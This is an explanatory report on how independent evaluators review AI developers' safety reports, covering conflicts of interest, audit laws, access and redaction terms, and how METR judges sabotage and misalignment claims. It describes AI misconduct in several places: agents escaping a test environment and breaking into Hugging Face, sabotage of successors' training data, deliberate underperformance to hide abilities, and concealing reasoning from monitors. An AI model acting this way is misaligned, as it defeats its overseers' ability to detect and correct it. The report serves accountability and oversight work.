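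The policy also requires reviewers to have significant experience with tests for dangerous abilities, including knowledge of how such tests can mislead. They should have incentives to be candid, which according to Anthropic rules out teams whose revenue, reputation and success depend entirely on AI companies continuing to work with them. Because of the word "entirely", that example would not cover a team that earned nine-tenths of its income from AI developers.

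The rules on conflicts of interest are stricter. The reviewing organisation, the people who conduct the review and everyone above them in the organisation must have no financial interest in Anthropic. None of these people may be a relative, romantic partner or housemate of anyone at the company. The policy has no rule on fees, so Anthropic can choose whether to pay a reviewer.

The trustees are well placed to judge a proposed reviewer because they receive regular briefings and the full risk report, and they do not profit from a flattering review. However, they can only reject the company's candidate, not appoint their own, and the policy does not require them to explain their decisions publicly. The board could also remove these powers, since it only has to consult the trust before changing the policy, although the trust's role in appointing directors makes that less likely.

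### California's register

California's governor signed two laws on AI auditors on 9 September 2026. Neither requires a developer to hire one, unlike the law in Illinois.

The first, SB 813, creates a designation, "independent verification organisation", for auditors who have shown that they can assess the risks of AI systems. According to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the state's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to decide how auditors apply, what criteria they must meet and when they can lose the designation. A verifier may charge the company it assesses a reasonable market rate, but neither the payment nor its size may depend on the result. The verifier must also not depend on that company for its operations or management. Each designated verifier must report every year on its methods and on any changes in its funding that affect its independence.

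Developers have only a modest incentive to use these verifiers. If someone sues a developer over harm from its AI, a court may consider an audit but does not have to treat it as decisive. The original bill offered a much stronger incentive. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), it would have given developers immunity from civil claims over models that a private body had certified. That would have drawn many developers into the scheme, but it would also have made a lenient certifier extremely valuable to them. A later version, described by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, would have set up a state commission to write minimum and advanced safety standards. The legislature dropped both the immunity and the commission.

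The second law, AB 1405, sets up a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, only registered auditors may carry out "covered" audits, which assess the internal controls or processes a company needs to comply with state law. The enacted text, in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), probably covers a check on whether a developer has followed the safety framework that California already requires it to publish, but probably not a voluntary review, such as METR's, of the reasoning in a risk report.

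Registered auditors may not:

- have a financial, business or other interest that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence, although a reasonable fee does not count as one
- audit a system or process that they materially helped to design or run
- assign someone who had a material role in the subject of the audit as the company's employee in the previous 12 months
- let the individuals on an audit seek or accept a job with the company while they are working on it.

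An earlier version also barred auditors from working for the company for a year after the audit. The enacted text has no such rule, so an auditor could apply for a job there right after submitting the report, which gives auditors who hope to be hired a reason to write a flattering one.

A register makes it easier to find out who an auditor is, and the state can remove those who break the rules. But registration under AB 1405 does not test an auditor's skill. Auditors supply their certifications, a description of their services and their standard procedure, and the state publishes a notice that it does not endorse them. Companies can still choose the most lenient auditor on the register. Designation under SB 813 should be a better guide to quality, because the agency has to consider expertise before it designates anyone.

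Registration fees could be a problem for small evaluators. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) reported an official estimate of $5 million to $10 million a year to run an earlier version of the scheme. If fees had to cover the lower figure and 50 auditors registered, each would pay $100,000 a year. The law allows the agency to charge less than the full cost, and the agency may have to do so if it wants nonprofits to register.

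Justine Gluck, a policy analyst quoted by MLex (2026), expects 2027 to be "the year of the AI audit" and sees the two laws as groundwork for later audit requirements. The register will take longer. If Anthropic keeps to its promised rate, it will publish at least four more risk reports before 2029.

### What happened when factories could not choose their auditors

The best evidence on assigning reviewers comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, which requires its more polluting factories to submit an annual environmental audit. Each factory traditionally chose and paid its own auditor. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues describe a two-year experiment they ran with the state's pollution regulator, covering 473 factories.

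About half the factories kept the usual system. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them from a common pool, at a fixed rate high enough to cover proper measurements. A second team then repeated the auditors' readings at some of these factories. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of factories exceeded the legal limit for particulates, the fine solid matter in smoke. Independent measurements showed that 59 per cent did. Suspiciously many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to falsely report that a factory complied.

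The factories also cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the other group, and the worst polluters made most of the reductions. The factories probably polluted less because honest reports now reached a regulator that could close a factory or have its electricity cut off.

Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the main problem was their incentives rather than a few unusually dishonest firms. But the researchers introduced the changes together, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed.

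### Assigning reviewers when there are very few

Random assignment worked in Gujarat because many auditors could measure the smoke from a chimney, but only a handful of organisations can judge whether a model might sabotage its own safety tests. If two of a regulator's four qualified reviewers had a conflict of interest with the company, only two would remain, and the company could easily guess which to expect. Random assignment could also replace a reviewer who has spent months learning how a developer's systems work with a newcomer, who would probably do a worse job.

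A regulator could instead appoint one reviewer for a fixed term, such as two years, and then replace it. The reviewer would have time to learn, and the company could not dismiss it for being harsh. The regulator would also need to be independent, because a government that wanted to protect its leading AI company could assign a weak reviewer.

The common pool would be easier to copy, since it works even with a single reviewer. Developers could pay a levy in proportion to their revenue, and someone other than the developers could use it to pay the reviewers. Reviewers also need access to unreleased models, which only the developer can provide. The rules would have to guarantee that access, or a company could still punish a critical reviewer by denying it.

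A second team can re-check some parts of a review, for example by repeating a test of a model's abilities and comparing the scores. It cannot measure whether "very low" is the right description of a risk, and nobody can pay a reviewer by the accuracy of a judgement that may never be proved right or wrong. Two reviewers could still assess the same section without seeing each other's drafts, and any disagreement would show readers that the conclusion depended on who wrote the review. Agreement would be somewhat weaker evidence than in Gujarat, because people in a small field tend to share assumptions.

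Gujarat's auditors reported false numbers, which is cruder than what critics fear from AI reviewers. An AI reviewer who wanted to please a developer could report every number correctly but ask easier questions, or describe a serious gap as an opportunity for further work, and re-measurement would not detect either.

### Government institutes

A government institute can review a developer's safety report without taking the developer's money. It can also hire staff with security clearance and compare the developer's claims about biological weapons with classified intelligence, which a private reviewer may never see. Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, is the best-known example.

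The main risk of using a government institute as the reviewer is that the government has other interests. It may want the developer to build data centres in the country, or its armed forces may use the developer's models. Japan's nuclear regulator was part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power, and British officials controlled whether the public saw the reports on Huawei. An institute also has limited power over foreign companies. Most leading developers are American, and the British institute depends on their cooperation to test models before release.

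A government institute could still provide a valuable second opinion, especially if the law protected its right to publish. It would be less convincing as the only reviewer of a company that its own government badly wanted to succeed.

### Who pays the present evaluators

METR is the clearest example of an evaluator that does not charge. Its funding comes from donations by foundations and individuals, apart from a small contract to give technical advice to the European AI Office. Its supporters include the Pew Charitable Trusts, Britain's AI Security Institute and the Audacious Project, which is housed at TED. METR has not accepted money from AI companies, but it makes significant use of free access to their models for evaluations and its own research.

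METR's budget has grown quickly. In its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), it sought about $5 million for each of its three main lines of work in 2026. By August 2026, it had raised around $71 million in commitments within six months. Its website names at least 27 technical staff.

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which campaigns for independent audits, is smaller. Miles Brundage founded it after leaving OpenAI, where he had led policy research. At launch it had raised $7.5 million and was aiming for $13 million to cover 14 staff, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*.

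Commercial evaluators charge for their work, as the auditors under the Digital Services Act do. The fee can pay for more staff, and the contract lets the developer demand competent work on time. But the ban on result-based payment in SB 813 removes only the crudest incentive. An auditor paid a flat fee of $1 million usually hopes to be hired again, and so still has a reason to please the client.

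Donations create incentives too. Some of METR's supporters give money because they worry about catastrophic risks from AI, and an alarming finding may impress them more than a reassuring one. A developer could reasonably raise this concern, but it seems a smaller problem than dependence on the company under review, because METR has many donors and can afford to lose one.

### Is the field too close to the companies?

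Critics say that evaluators are few, depend on developers' goodwill and move in the same circles as the developers' staff. Each complaint has some merit.

The best-documented problem is that reviewers depend on the companies they review. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies have "all the bargaining power". For example, the nonprofit SecureBio agreed to assess the biological abilities of OpenAI's Astra model in five business days, but it got four and had to reduce the scope of its work. METR has acknowledged that its free access and its work with unreleased models give it an incentive to stay on good terms with AI companies.

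METR's main reply is that it does not need AI developers' money and can publish what it finds. Its November review of Anthropic's report lends this some support, because METR raised doubts about the early warning threshold that were inconvenient for the company. A harder test would be a review that rejected a company's main conclusion shortly before a major release.

Several evaluators have also tried to strengthen their position together by adopting AEF-1, a voluntary standard under which they disclose their working conditions and conflicts of interest. SecureBio's lost day became public through such a disclosure. If all credible evaluators refused to work below a certain standard, a developer could not get easier terms by switching evaluators. For now, evaluators mostly disclose poor conditions and accept them anyway. Kokotajlo would prefer a law that requires external evaluations and specifies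 how extensive they must be.

Personal ties are harder to measure. People move between developers and evaluators, partly because few others have the skills. Anthropic's rule against reviewers who share a home with its employees is sensible in a field where friends and former colleagues often end up on opposite sides of a review, though it would look strange in a contract with an accountancy firm. The usual argument for using former employees as reviewers is that their experience inside the company helps them know where to look. That is a good reason to hire them, but not to let them review their old team's work.

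Evaluators disagree about donations from people who work at AI companies. Barnes, who founded METR, once wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that it was open to such gifts as long as they did not come from senior decision-makers and made up less than half of its funding. METR has since ruled out any donation from employees of frontier AI companies. AVERI has accepted such donations, and Brundage defends this by saying that the donors "know where the bodies are buried" and want more accountability. They may well be sincere, but many employees also own shares in their company, so a reader of a favourable AVERI report would have to wonder whether the donors' financial interests had influenced it. METR's stricter rule avoids this doubt, and METR can afford it with $71 million in new commitments, but a new evaluator may find it much harder to turn the money down.

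## What the reviewer may see and publish

To criticise a company's safety report, a reviewer needs to see the relevant evidence and be free to publish without the company's permission. Independent funding does little for a reviewer who lacks either. A reviewer who reads only public documents can publish freely but has little to add, while full access under a duty of secrecy allows the reviewer to help the company but not the public.

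Until recently, most outside evaluators tested models by sending prompts through a remote interface and reading the answers. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) argues that such testing reveals little about how a company uses and controls its models internally. The nonprofit METR tried a closer arrangement in March 2026, when a staff member spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents (models that carry out tasks with little supervision). That summer, METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The investigators could not query the model involved and had no direct access to the relevant infrastructure data.

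### Anthropic's three tiers

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it was sorting its outside evaluators into three tiers, which NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes:

1. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
2. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can require redactions, and the evaluators can challenge these in public.
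3. Those in the highest tier have access much like an employee's, with publication rights similar to the middle tier's.

METR is the only evaluator in the highest tier. Six of its staff have company computers, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic employees may share information with them as they would with a colleague working on the same risks. The six do not have access to customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture (the design of the underlying networks).

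Anthropic withholds the architecture because METR may also work for its competitors, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, though the company says it will generally try to share such details when they really matter. The six evaluators are also cut off from the rest of METR, including researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects, none of whom can see what they are doing. This makes leaks less likely, but the evaluators cannot show puzzling evidence to colleagues elsewhere at METR who would understand it better.

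Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions only in what it calls narrow, predefined categories. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal what was removed. METR's power to criticise comes from a voluntary agreement with Anthropic and not from any law.

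SecureBio, a nonprofit in the lowest tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, but it needs Anthropic's approval to publish its review. This seems to conflict with Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which leaves external reviewers free to publish. Presumably Anthropic does not count SecureBio's work as a review under that policy. A favourable review from this tier deserves less weight, because the company can block unfavourable ones. Anthropic has said that it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the review.

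Anthropic defends the approval right on the grounds that new evaluators are still learning how its models work. An inexperienced evaluator could misread a test result and cause needless alarm. But a right to comment on the draft would be enough to correct mistakes, and the company could publish a reply if the evaluator ignored its comments.

Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to bank supervision, where regulators place examiners inside the largest banks, but concedes that the parallel is imperfect. Bank examiners mostly keep their findings confidential, but they work for an authority that can order a bank to change its behaviour. METR cannot order Anthropic to do anything, so it depends on publication far more than a bank examiner does.

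### From approval to redaction

Evaluators' publication terms varied considerably during 2026. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning. METR wrote each company a private report, and the company then decided what non-public information METR could disclose. The companies had no right to approve the public report, and METR sent them a draft a week before publication only to notify them.

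METR was unusually open about the weaknesses of this exercise. Any company could have withdrawn without the public finding out, until it approved the use of its information. METR mentioned redactions only when it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it needed a fairly strong reason to contest one. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and it avoided inviting comparisons between the companies. It attributed several of these choices to its need for good working relationships. These choices are understandable in a pilot, but because companies could withdraw without public notice, readers cannot tell whether any company besides the four participants started and dropped out.

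OpenAI set stricter terms that summer. Between 21 July and 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to test the company's system for monitoring its agents. OpenAI staff accompanied both researchers on site, and the devices they used never left the building. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a full 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary in October. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators were not free to independently disclose any redactions, so readers cannot tell whether the most serious findings are missing.

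In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. In private, both companies were apparently seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish as late as 5 October, according to two people cited in *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report published by The Indian Express. One of them said that Anthropic's position seemed to have shifted by 8 October.

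Anthropic told Reuters that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods and conclusions. OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports. The sources were anonymous and the companies' denials were partial, so it is hard to know how much their accounts differ. A contract that Reuters saw is firmer evidence. It could bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. If the company also decides what counts as confidential, such a clause can work much like a veto.

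METR's November study of how far AI is accelerating AI development at Anthropic shows that redaction can keep important findings from the public even when the developer has no veto. METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before and that it saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes METR's statement that the public version omitted some of the findings that most informed its conclusions about risk. In the spring report, METR had been able to state that the companies had withheld nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the text.

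METR spent months on the later investigation with deep access, so it probably learned more that Anthropic wanted to protect than it had for the spring report. The spring report was therefore not necessarily the more open of the two. A reviewer who has seen nothing secret can publish without redactions. Readers can learn little about a review from the number of redactions unless they also know what the reviewer saw and how much of the argument depends on the missing parts.

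METR has usually tried to supply this information. For its first review of an Anthropic report, in October 2025, METR received both the redacted and unredacted drafts from Anthropic and commented on the difference. When it reviewed the section on automated research in the February 2026 report, METR saw five passages that the public could not, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. It also tried to indicate wherever non-public evidence had influenced its conclusions.

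### How to judge a redaction

The day before Anthropic's announcement in October, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. Disclosing a redaction is more useful if the reviewer also explains whether it was reasonable, which depends on its scope, justification, balance and materiality.

Suppose a reviewer writes that a company uses 40 per cent of its computing power for experiments that AI agents run on their own, up from 10 per cent six months earlier. The reviewer concludes that research will probably speed up further. The company wants to remove both figures.

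The reviewer would first check whether the redacted figures belong to a category of redactions that the two sides agreed on in advance. They do if the agreement covers details of computing power. The company would then have to justify the redaction by naming a specific harm. It might argue that a competitor could work out how much the company was spending on automated research and copy its strategy. The company could not just say that the figures are confidential, since nearly everything an embedded reviewer sees is confidential.

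The reviewer would next weigh that harm against what readers would lose. A compromise seems possible, in which the reviewer writes that the share had "more than doubled and is now substantial". This would tell readers most of what they need without giving competitors the exact figures. Finally, the reviewer would consider whether the redaction is material, meaning whether a reader needs the figures to assess the conclusion. The growth matters a lot here, more than the exact percentages, so the less specific wording would probably be enough. If the company insisted on removing the whole sentence, the reviewer should state that an important part of the evidence for further acceleration is missing.

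Suppose the company also wants to remove a sentence saying that its safety staff objected to the experiments. That sentence gives competitors no technical help and fits none of the agreed categories. The only obvious harm is embarrassment, so the reviewer should refuse.

A company can still abuse a rule like this by drafting the categories broadly. "Information about training", for example, could cover nearly every cause of a model's bad behaviour. The wording of the categories therefore matters more than how often a company uses them, and outsiders can assess the wording only if the agreement is public.

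### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside organisations for what it called the first phase of embedded assessments. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes what each will examine.

Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, will look for signs that OpenAI's models could covertly work against the company's intentions. METR will search for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful actions. METR also has a preliminary agreement to test OpenAI's monitoring again. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's tests of its models' alignment after the main training. Goodfire, which analyses the internal workings of models, will help to monitor and debug training runs.

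These jobs are not equally independent. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that this looked to him a lot like contract work. He also mentions a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but a firm that helps improve a training run is badly placed to judge that run.

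Apollo has published the most detail about its terms. Six of its researchers will work at OpenAI for four months and examine four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers, that demanding tests do not bring out subversion, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind any attempt would be detectable. Apollo will publish two reports with its methods, conclusions and limitations, including questions it could not assess.

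According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but has agreed not to do so merely because the information is unfavourable. The same principle applies to redactions. These may remove the evidence behind a conclusion, though Apollo can explain how a redaction affects what readers can assess.

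Apollo also cannot publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a team skipped a safety check to meet a deadline. If Apollo can verify this from the company's logs, it can report it. If there is no record and OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, but it cannot publish the engineer's account.

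This rule protects the company from rumours, and a careful reviewer would look for confirmation anyway. But it gives OpenAI control over evidence that may exist only in someone's memory. OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo may talk to, though Apollo can suggest names. The researchers must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches them. An employee who thinks a manager has hidden a problem would be unwise to raise it this way. Treaty committees have far less access in most respects, but they let civil society groups brief them in private.

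### Altman's September pledge

On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to the company's systems, in response to a similar pledge from Anthropic. Critics say the November terms of these agreements fall well short of that promise.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. Von Arx said that conversations with employees show outsiders what they have failed to ask about. A reviewer who can see only what is relevant to four agreed claims is unlikely to discover a more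 important one outside them.

OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to more employees and have a way to get official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, a member of its staff, described the access as deep and said it covers some of the most sensitive tools its researchers use.

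Both descriptions can be accurate. Source code, unreleased models and training data are much more than most outside evaluators have received, and OpenAI had no legal duty to offer them. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme for this reason but concludes that it does not meet Altman's commitment. He notes that OpenAI's announcement mentions its promises under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement on AI safety that several companies signed in September, but not Altman's pledge of 12 September.

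Apollo's terms do not fulfil OpenAI's pledge by the standard that Charnock and colleagues propose. Under that standard, evaluators should have the same access as employees who carry out similar risk assessments, or as senior alignment researchers. OpenAI's own risk assessors presumably do not need the company's permission to talk to a colleague they have not met before. The standard is more exact than "employee-like", which OpenAI could argue is vague because most employees of a large company cannot see everything either. Anthropic's arrangement with METR, which began a month earlier, makes it harder to argue that closer access is impractical. OpenAI could still meet the pledge in a later phase, most obviously by letting employees approach assessors in confidence.

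### Terms that would make a review credible

Charnock and colleagues recommend that developers and evaluators agree on access, security, independence and legal protection before an assessment starts. They say the developer should then provide anything else the evaluator asks for, unless it has a specific reason to refuse and explains it. This reverses the usual burden, since an evaluator whose agreement is limited to particular claims and models has to justify each request.

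They distinguish four levels of disclosure: saying nothing, announcing that a review took place, publishing a summary and publishing a detailed report. They recommend detailed reports, continuous assessment and a narrow right for the developer to redact. The evaluator should keep editorial control and say whether a redaction matters to the conclusions. If a serious concern remains unresolved, the evaluator should be able to take it to the board or another oversight body and, as the practice matures, to a government. The developer should publish a plan for the recommendations it accepts.

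| | Staff contact | What the public gets | What the evaluator may say about redactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July–August 2026 | Some technical staff | A broad summary | Nothing without OpenAI's agreement |
| Apollo at OpenAI, announced November 2026 | Staff whom OpenAI has approved | Two reports with methods, conclusions and limitations | How they affect the conclusions |
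| METR at Anthropic, announced October 2026 | Staff may talk as they would to a colleague, outside the excluded categories | METR's own assessments, without a veto | Whether they were justified |
| Charnock and colleagues' recommendation | The same as for comparable employees | Detailed reports at least every quarter | Whether they matter to the conclusions |

METR's terms at Anthropic come closest to the recommendation. However, Anthropic still decides which outside organisation enters the highest tier, and nothing prevents it from offering the next evaluator less favourable terms.

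*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Miles Brundage and other researchers, proposes a common scale that would help readers compare such arrangements. Its four assurance levels range from an audit of a particular system over a limited period to continuous verification that is meant to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. If evaluators used the scale, a company could not present a short, restricted audit as equivalent to a long, thorough one. METR's work at Anthropic would probably fall short of the highest level, since Anthropic supplies the computers and internal tools and decides what is off limits.

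This kind of scale measures how much trust a clean result deserves, not how safe the company is. A dangerous company could rate high by commissioning a thorough audit, even if it failed the audit, and a careful company could rate low because it had only a superficial check.

### The case for secrecy, and its limits

Companies have three good reasons not to make public everything a reviewer sees. A detailed description of a weakness could help an attacker. Competitors could copy methods that cost a great deal to develop. And a report that explains how a company made its research faster could help other developers speed up too, which is a safety problem if the main worry is that everyone is moving too quickly. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives the first two reasons and names computing power and training as examples of commercially sensitive subjects.

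Evaluators can also be a security risk. In August 2026, METR disclosed that earlier that year attackers had stolen a key that gave access to public models, and had later probed METR's public-facing systems. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but its six staff at Anthropic would be a more attractive target.

These are mostly arguments for controlling how reviewers handle information, not for hiding it from them. Charnock and colleagues suggest vetting reviewers, limiting what they can take off the premises and imposing a waiting period before they work for a competitor. On-site work can even be safer than sending sensitive material to an outside office. However, some precautions have drawbacks that are easy to miss. The Indian Express reports that companies discussed having their own employees watch the embedded teams at work, which would discourage staff from speaking frankly.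 The companies also discussed barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. With so few qualified evaluators, that could leave some developers without a good one.

A company's reasons for keeping information from the public are harder to test, because outsiders cannot see what it is protecting. The argument that publication would help attackers is strong while a flaw remains open and much weaker once the company has fixed it. Protecting trade secrets justifies removing details that would let a competitor copy the company's methods, but it rarely justifies removing a conclusion. For example, a competitor could make little use of the sentence "the company's safeguards failed in most of our tests".

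The worry about speeding up rivals is the most difficult. A competitor could learn from an analysis of what limits the pace of AI research which obstacle to remove first, so Anthropic may have had a responsible motive for redacting that part of METR's November study. But legislators and other researchers need the same analysis to judge whether development is about to accelerate further. Anthropic also gains commercially from the redaction, so outsiders cannot establish its motive.

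In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues that the public needs the evidence even if it can trust the reviewer. Cotra's reason is that the science of losing control of AI is still too young for "verifying" and "auditing" to mean much. Companies do not make standardised claims that someone could cleanly confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model would try to escape human control. An accountant's short opinion is useful because other accountants would apply known rules to the same books, but two competent AI reviewers could disagree about what the same evidence means. Other researchers therefore need to see enough of it to find the mistake.

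Her argument is persuasive for test results, methods and the reasoning that connects them to a conclusion, but less so for instructions that would help someone misuse a model, which may be too dangerous to share even with a few people. For material between these extremes, a company could publish a range instead of an exact figure, or agree to lift a redaction after a year, when competitors have probably caught up. It could also show the full text to a second reviewer, who would publish an opinion on whether the evidence supports the first reviewer's conclusion.

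None of these arrangements settles who decides when a reviewer and a company disagree about a redaction. At present, Anthropic can insist on a redaction, and METR can object publicly but not reveal what was removed. Readers can't judge who is right without seeing the missing text. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could arbitrate, since it already receives the full risk report and its members do not profit from a flattering one.

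## Judging a safety report, step by step

A reviewer with good access and the right to publish still has to decide whether the developer's argument holds. METR's reviews are the best record of how to do this. METR reviewed Anthropic's safety reports five times between October 2025 and November 2026, and its longer reviews list each objection separately.

### From the claim to the recommendation

The reviewer starts by restating the claim and the argument for it. In its 2025 pilot report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) reduces the argument to nine ways sabotage could happen, such as a model poisoning its successors' training data, and three general reasons to think it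 unlikely: the models were unreliable at long and complex tasks, they could not reliably hide their reasoning on such tasks, and they probably had no stable dangerous goals. A summary like this makes it easier to see which parts the conclusion depends on. METR thought Anthropic should have made this clearer by stating which evidence, if wrong, would change the conclusion.

The next step is to check that the evidence is complete and fairly presented. METR sent Anthropic a list of assumptions that its assessment would depend on and asked the company to confirm each one. Several concerned the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, which Anthropic monitors for signs of bad intentions. If training penalises a model for writing down bad intentions, the model may learn to stop writing them down without giving them up. Anthropic first answered that there had been a negligible amount of such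 pressure. When METR asked for details, the company looked again, found that the amount may not have been negligible and revised parts of its report. METR also wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, to see whether theirs matched. It completed only one interview before it finished, and that employee's account matched the company's.

The reviewer then tests each inference by asking whether the conclusion would follow if the evidence were true. Anthropic took the fact that users could trick Opus 4 into ignoring its instructions as a sign that the model could not carry out complex plans. METR accepted the fact but thought it was barely any evidence for the conclusion, since a model can be both capable and easy to fool. Anthropic also argued that a misaligned model would seldom gain by deliberately doing badly in tests, because the company would then use it less.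 METR replied that such a model might want to hide its abilities until it had a better opportunity.

Inferences that combine several weak pieces of evidence need particular care. In its August 2026 report, Anthropic claims that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely". Four sub-claims support this, but in each Anthropic uses only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". They draw on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, how Anthropic trained the current models, and tests of those models' behavior.

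Combining test results can work if they are reasonably independent. Suppose a reviewer starts with odds of 1 to 4 (a 20 per cent chance) that a model is badly misaligned. A test result that is four times as likely from a safe model as from a misaligned one lowers the odds to 1 to 16, or about 6 per cent. A second, independent result of the same strength lowers them to 1 to 64, or about 1.5 per cent. But if any misaligned model that passes the first test would also pass the second, the second result adds nothing and the chance stays at about 6 per cent.

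A reviewer has other questions to ask when a developer argues that a model is unable to cause harm. Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) made this argument about scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developer did not intend. Their paper, *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, describes five tests of whether a model can get around oversight and eleven of whether it understands its own situation. They argue that a model that fails these tests is almost certainly unable to cause severe harm by scheming. A reviewer could accept every test result and still ask whether all dangerous schemes require these abilities, or whether the models would have done better with better tools.

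A reviewer also has to look for evidence that the company left out. For its March 2026 review of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR used outside research, its own measurements of how long a task the model could complete, and preliminary results from tests it had not released. METR noted some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment of the model had not caught, which suggested that there might be more that nobody had found.

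When the reviewer reaches a verdict, it helps to keep agreement with a claim separate from the quality of the argument for it. METR rates each major claim on whether the company has given enough information, whether the reasoning is sound, and whether METR agrees. It also grades its objections:

- **Minor:** very unlikely to change the report's key conclusion.
- **Significant:** adds meaningful uncertainty about a claim, but does not affect the key conclusion.
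- **Critical:** severe enough that it probably does affect the key conclusion.

Finally, the reviewer recommends changes. Recommendations are most useful if someone can later check whether the company followed them. In 2025, for example, METR advised Anthropic to test its monitoring systems on incidents that people had already identified, and to predict its models' performance before measuring it.

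### The survey of sixteen staff

Anthropic's "very low" rating for automated research in February 2026 rested mainly on its survey of sixteen staff about Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic shared the survey questions for METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May. The questions were a bigger problem than the small sample.

The most important question was whether the model could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools and software around it. The most sceptical answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who put the chance at 1 per cent would have had to choose the same answer as one who put it at 45 per cent. Even if everyone had chosen it, the survey would have shown only that they all put the chance below half, not that they thought it was "very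 low". Surveying a thousand people with the same options would not have fixed this, which is presumably why METR classed the sample size as a minor issue and the answer options as a significant one.

The wording may also have influenced the answers. The survey's title referred to ASL-4, Anthropic's name for a stricter level of protection, and staff read in the first line that their answers were a main input in deciding whether the model required it. The table containing the key question covered abilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR thought it plausible that this framing made employees somewhat more likely to understate the model's abilities, though it classed this as minor too.

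Five of the sixteen participants initially gave a more worrying answer. Anthropic contacted those five to ask what they had meant, and four of them then put the chance below 50 per cent. The fifth never answered the question directly. Anthropic decided that this person "was clearly answering something different", counted the missing answer as a "no", and reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR suggested it would be more accurate to say that one participant had not answered directly and the other fifteen had put the chance below 50 per cent after the follow-up.

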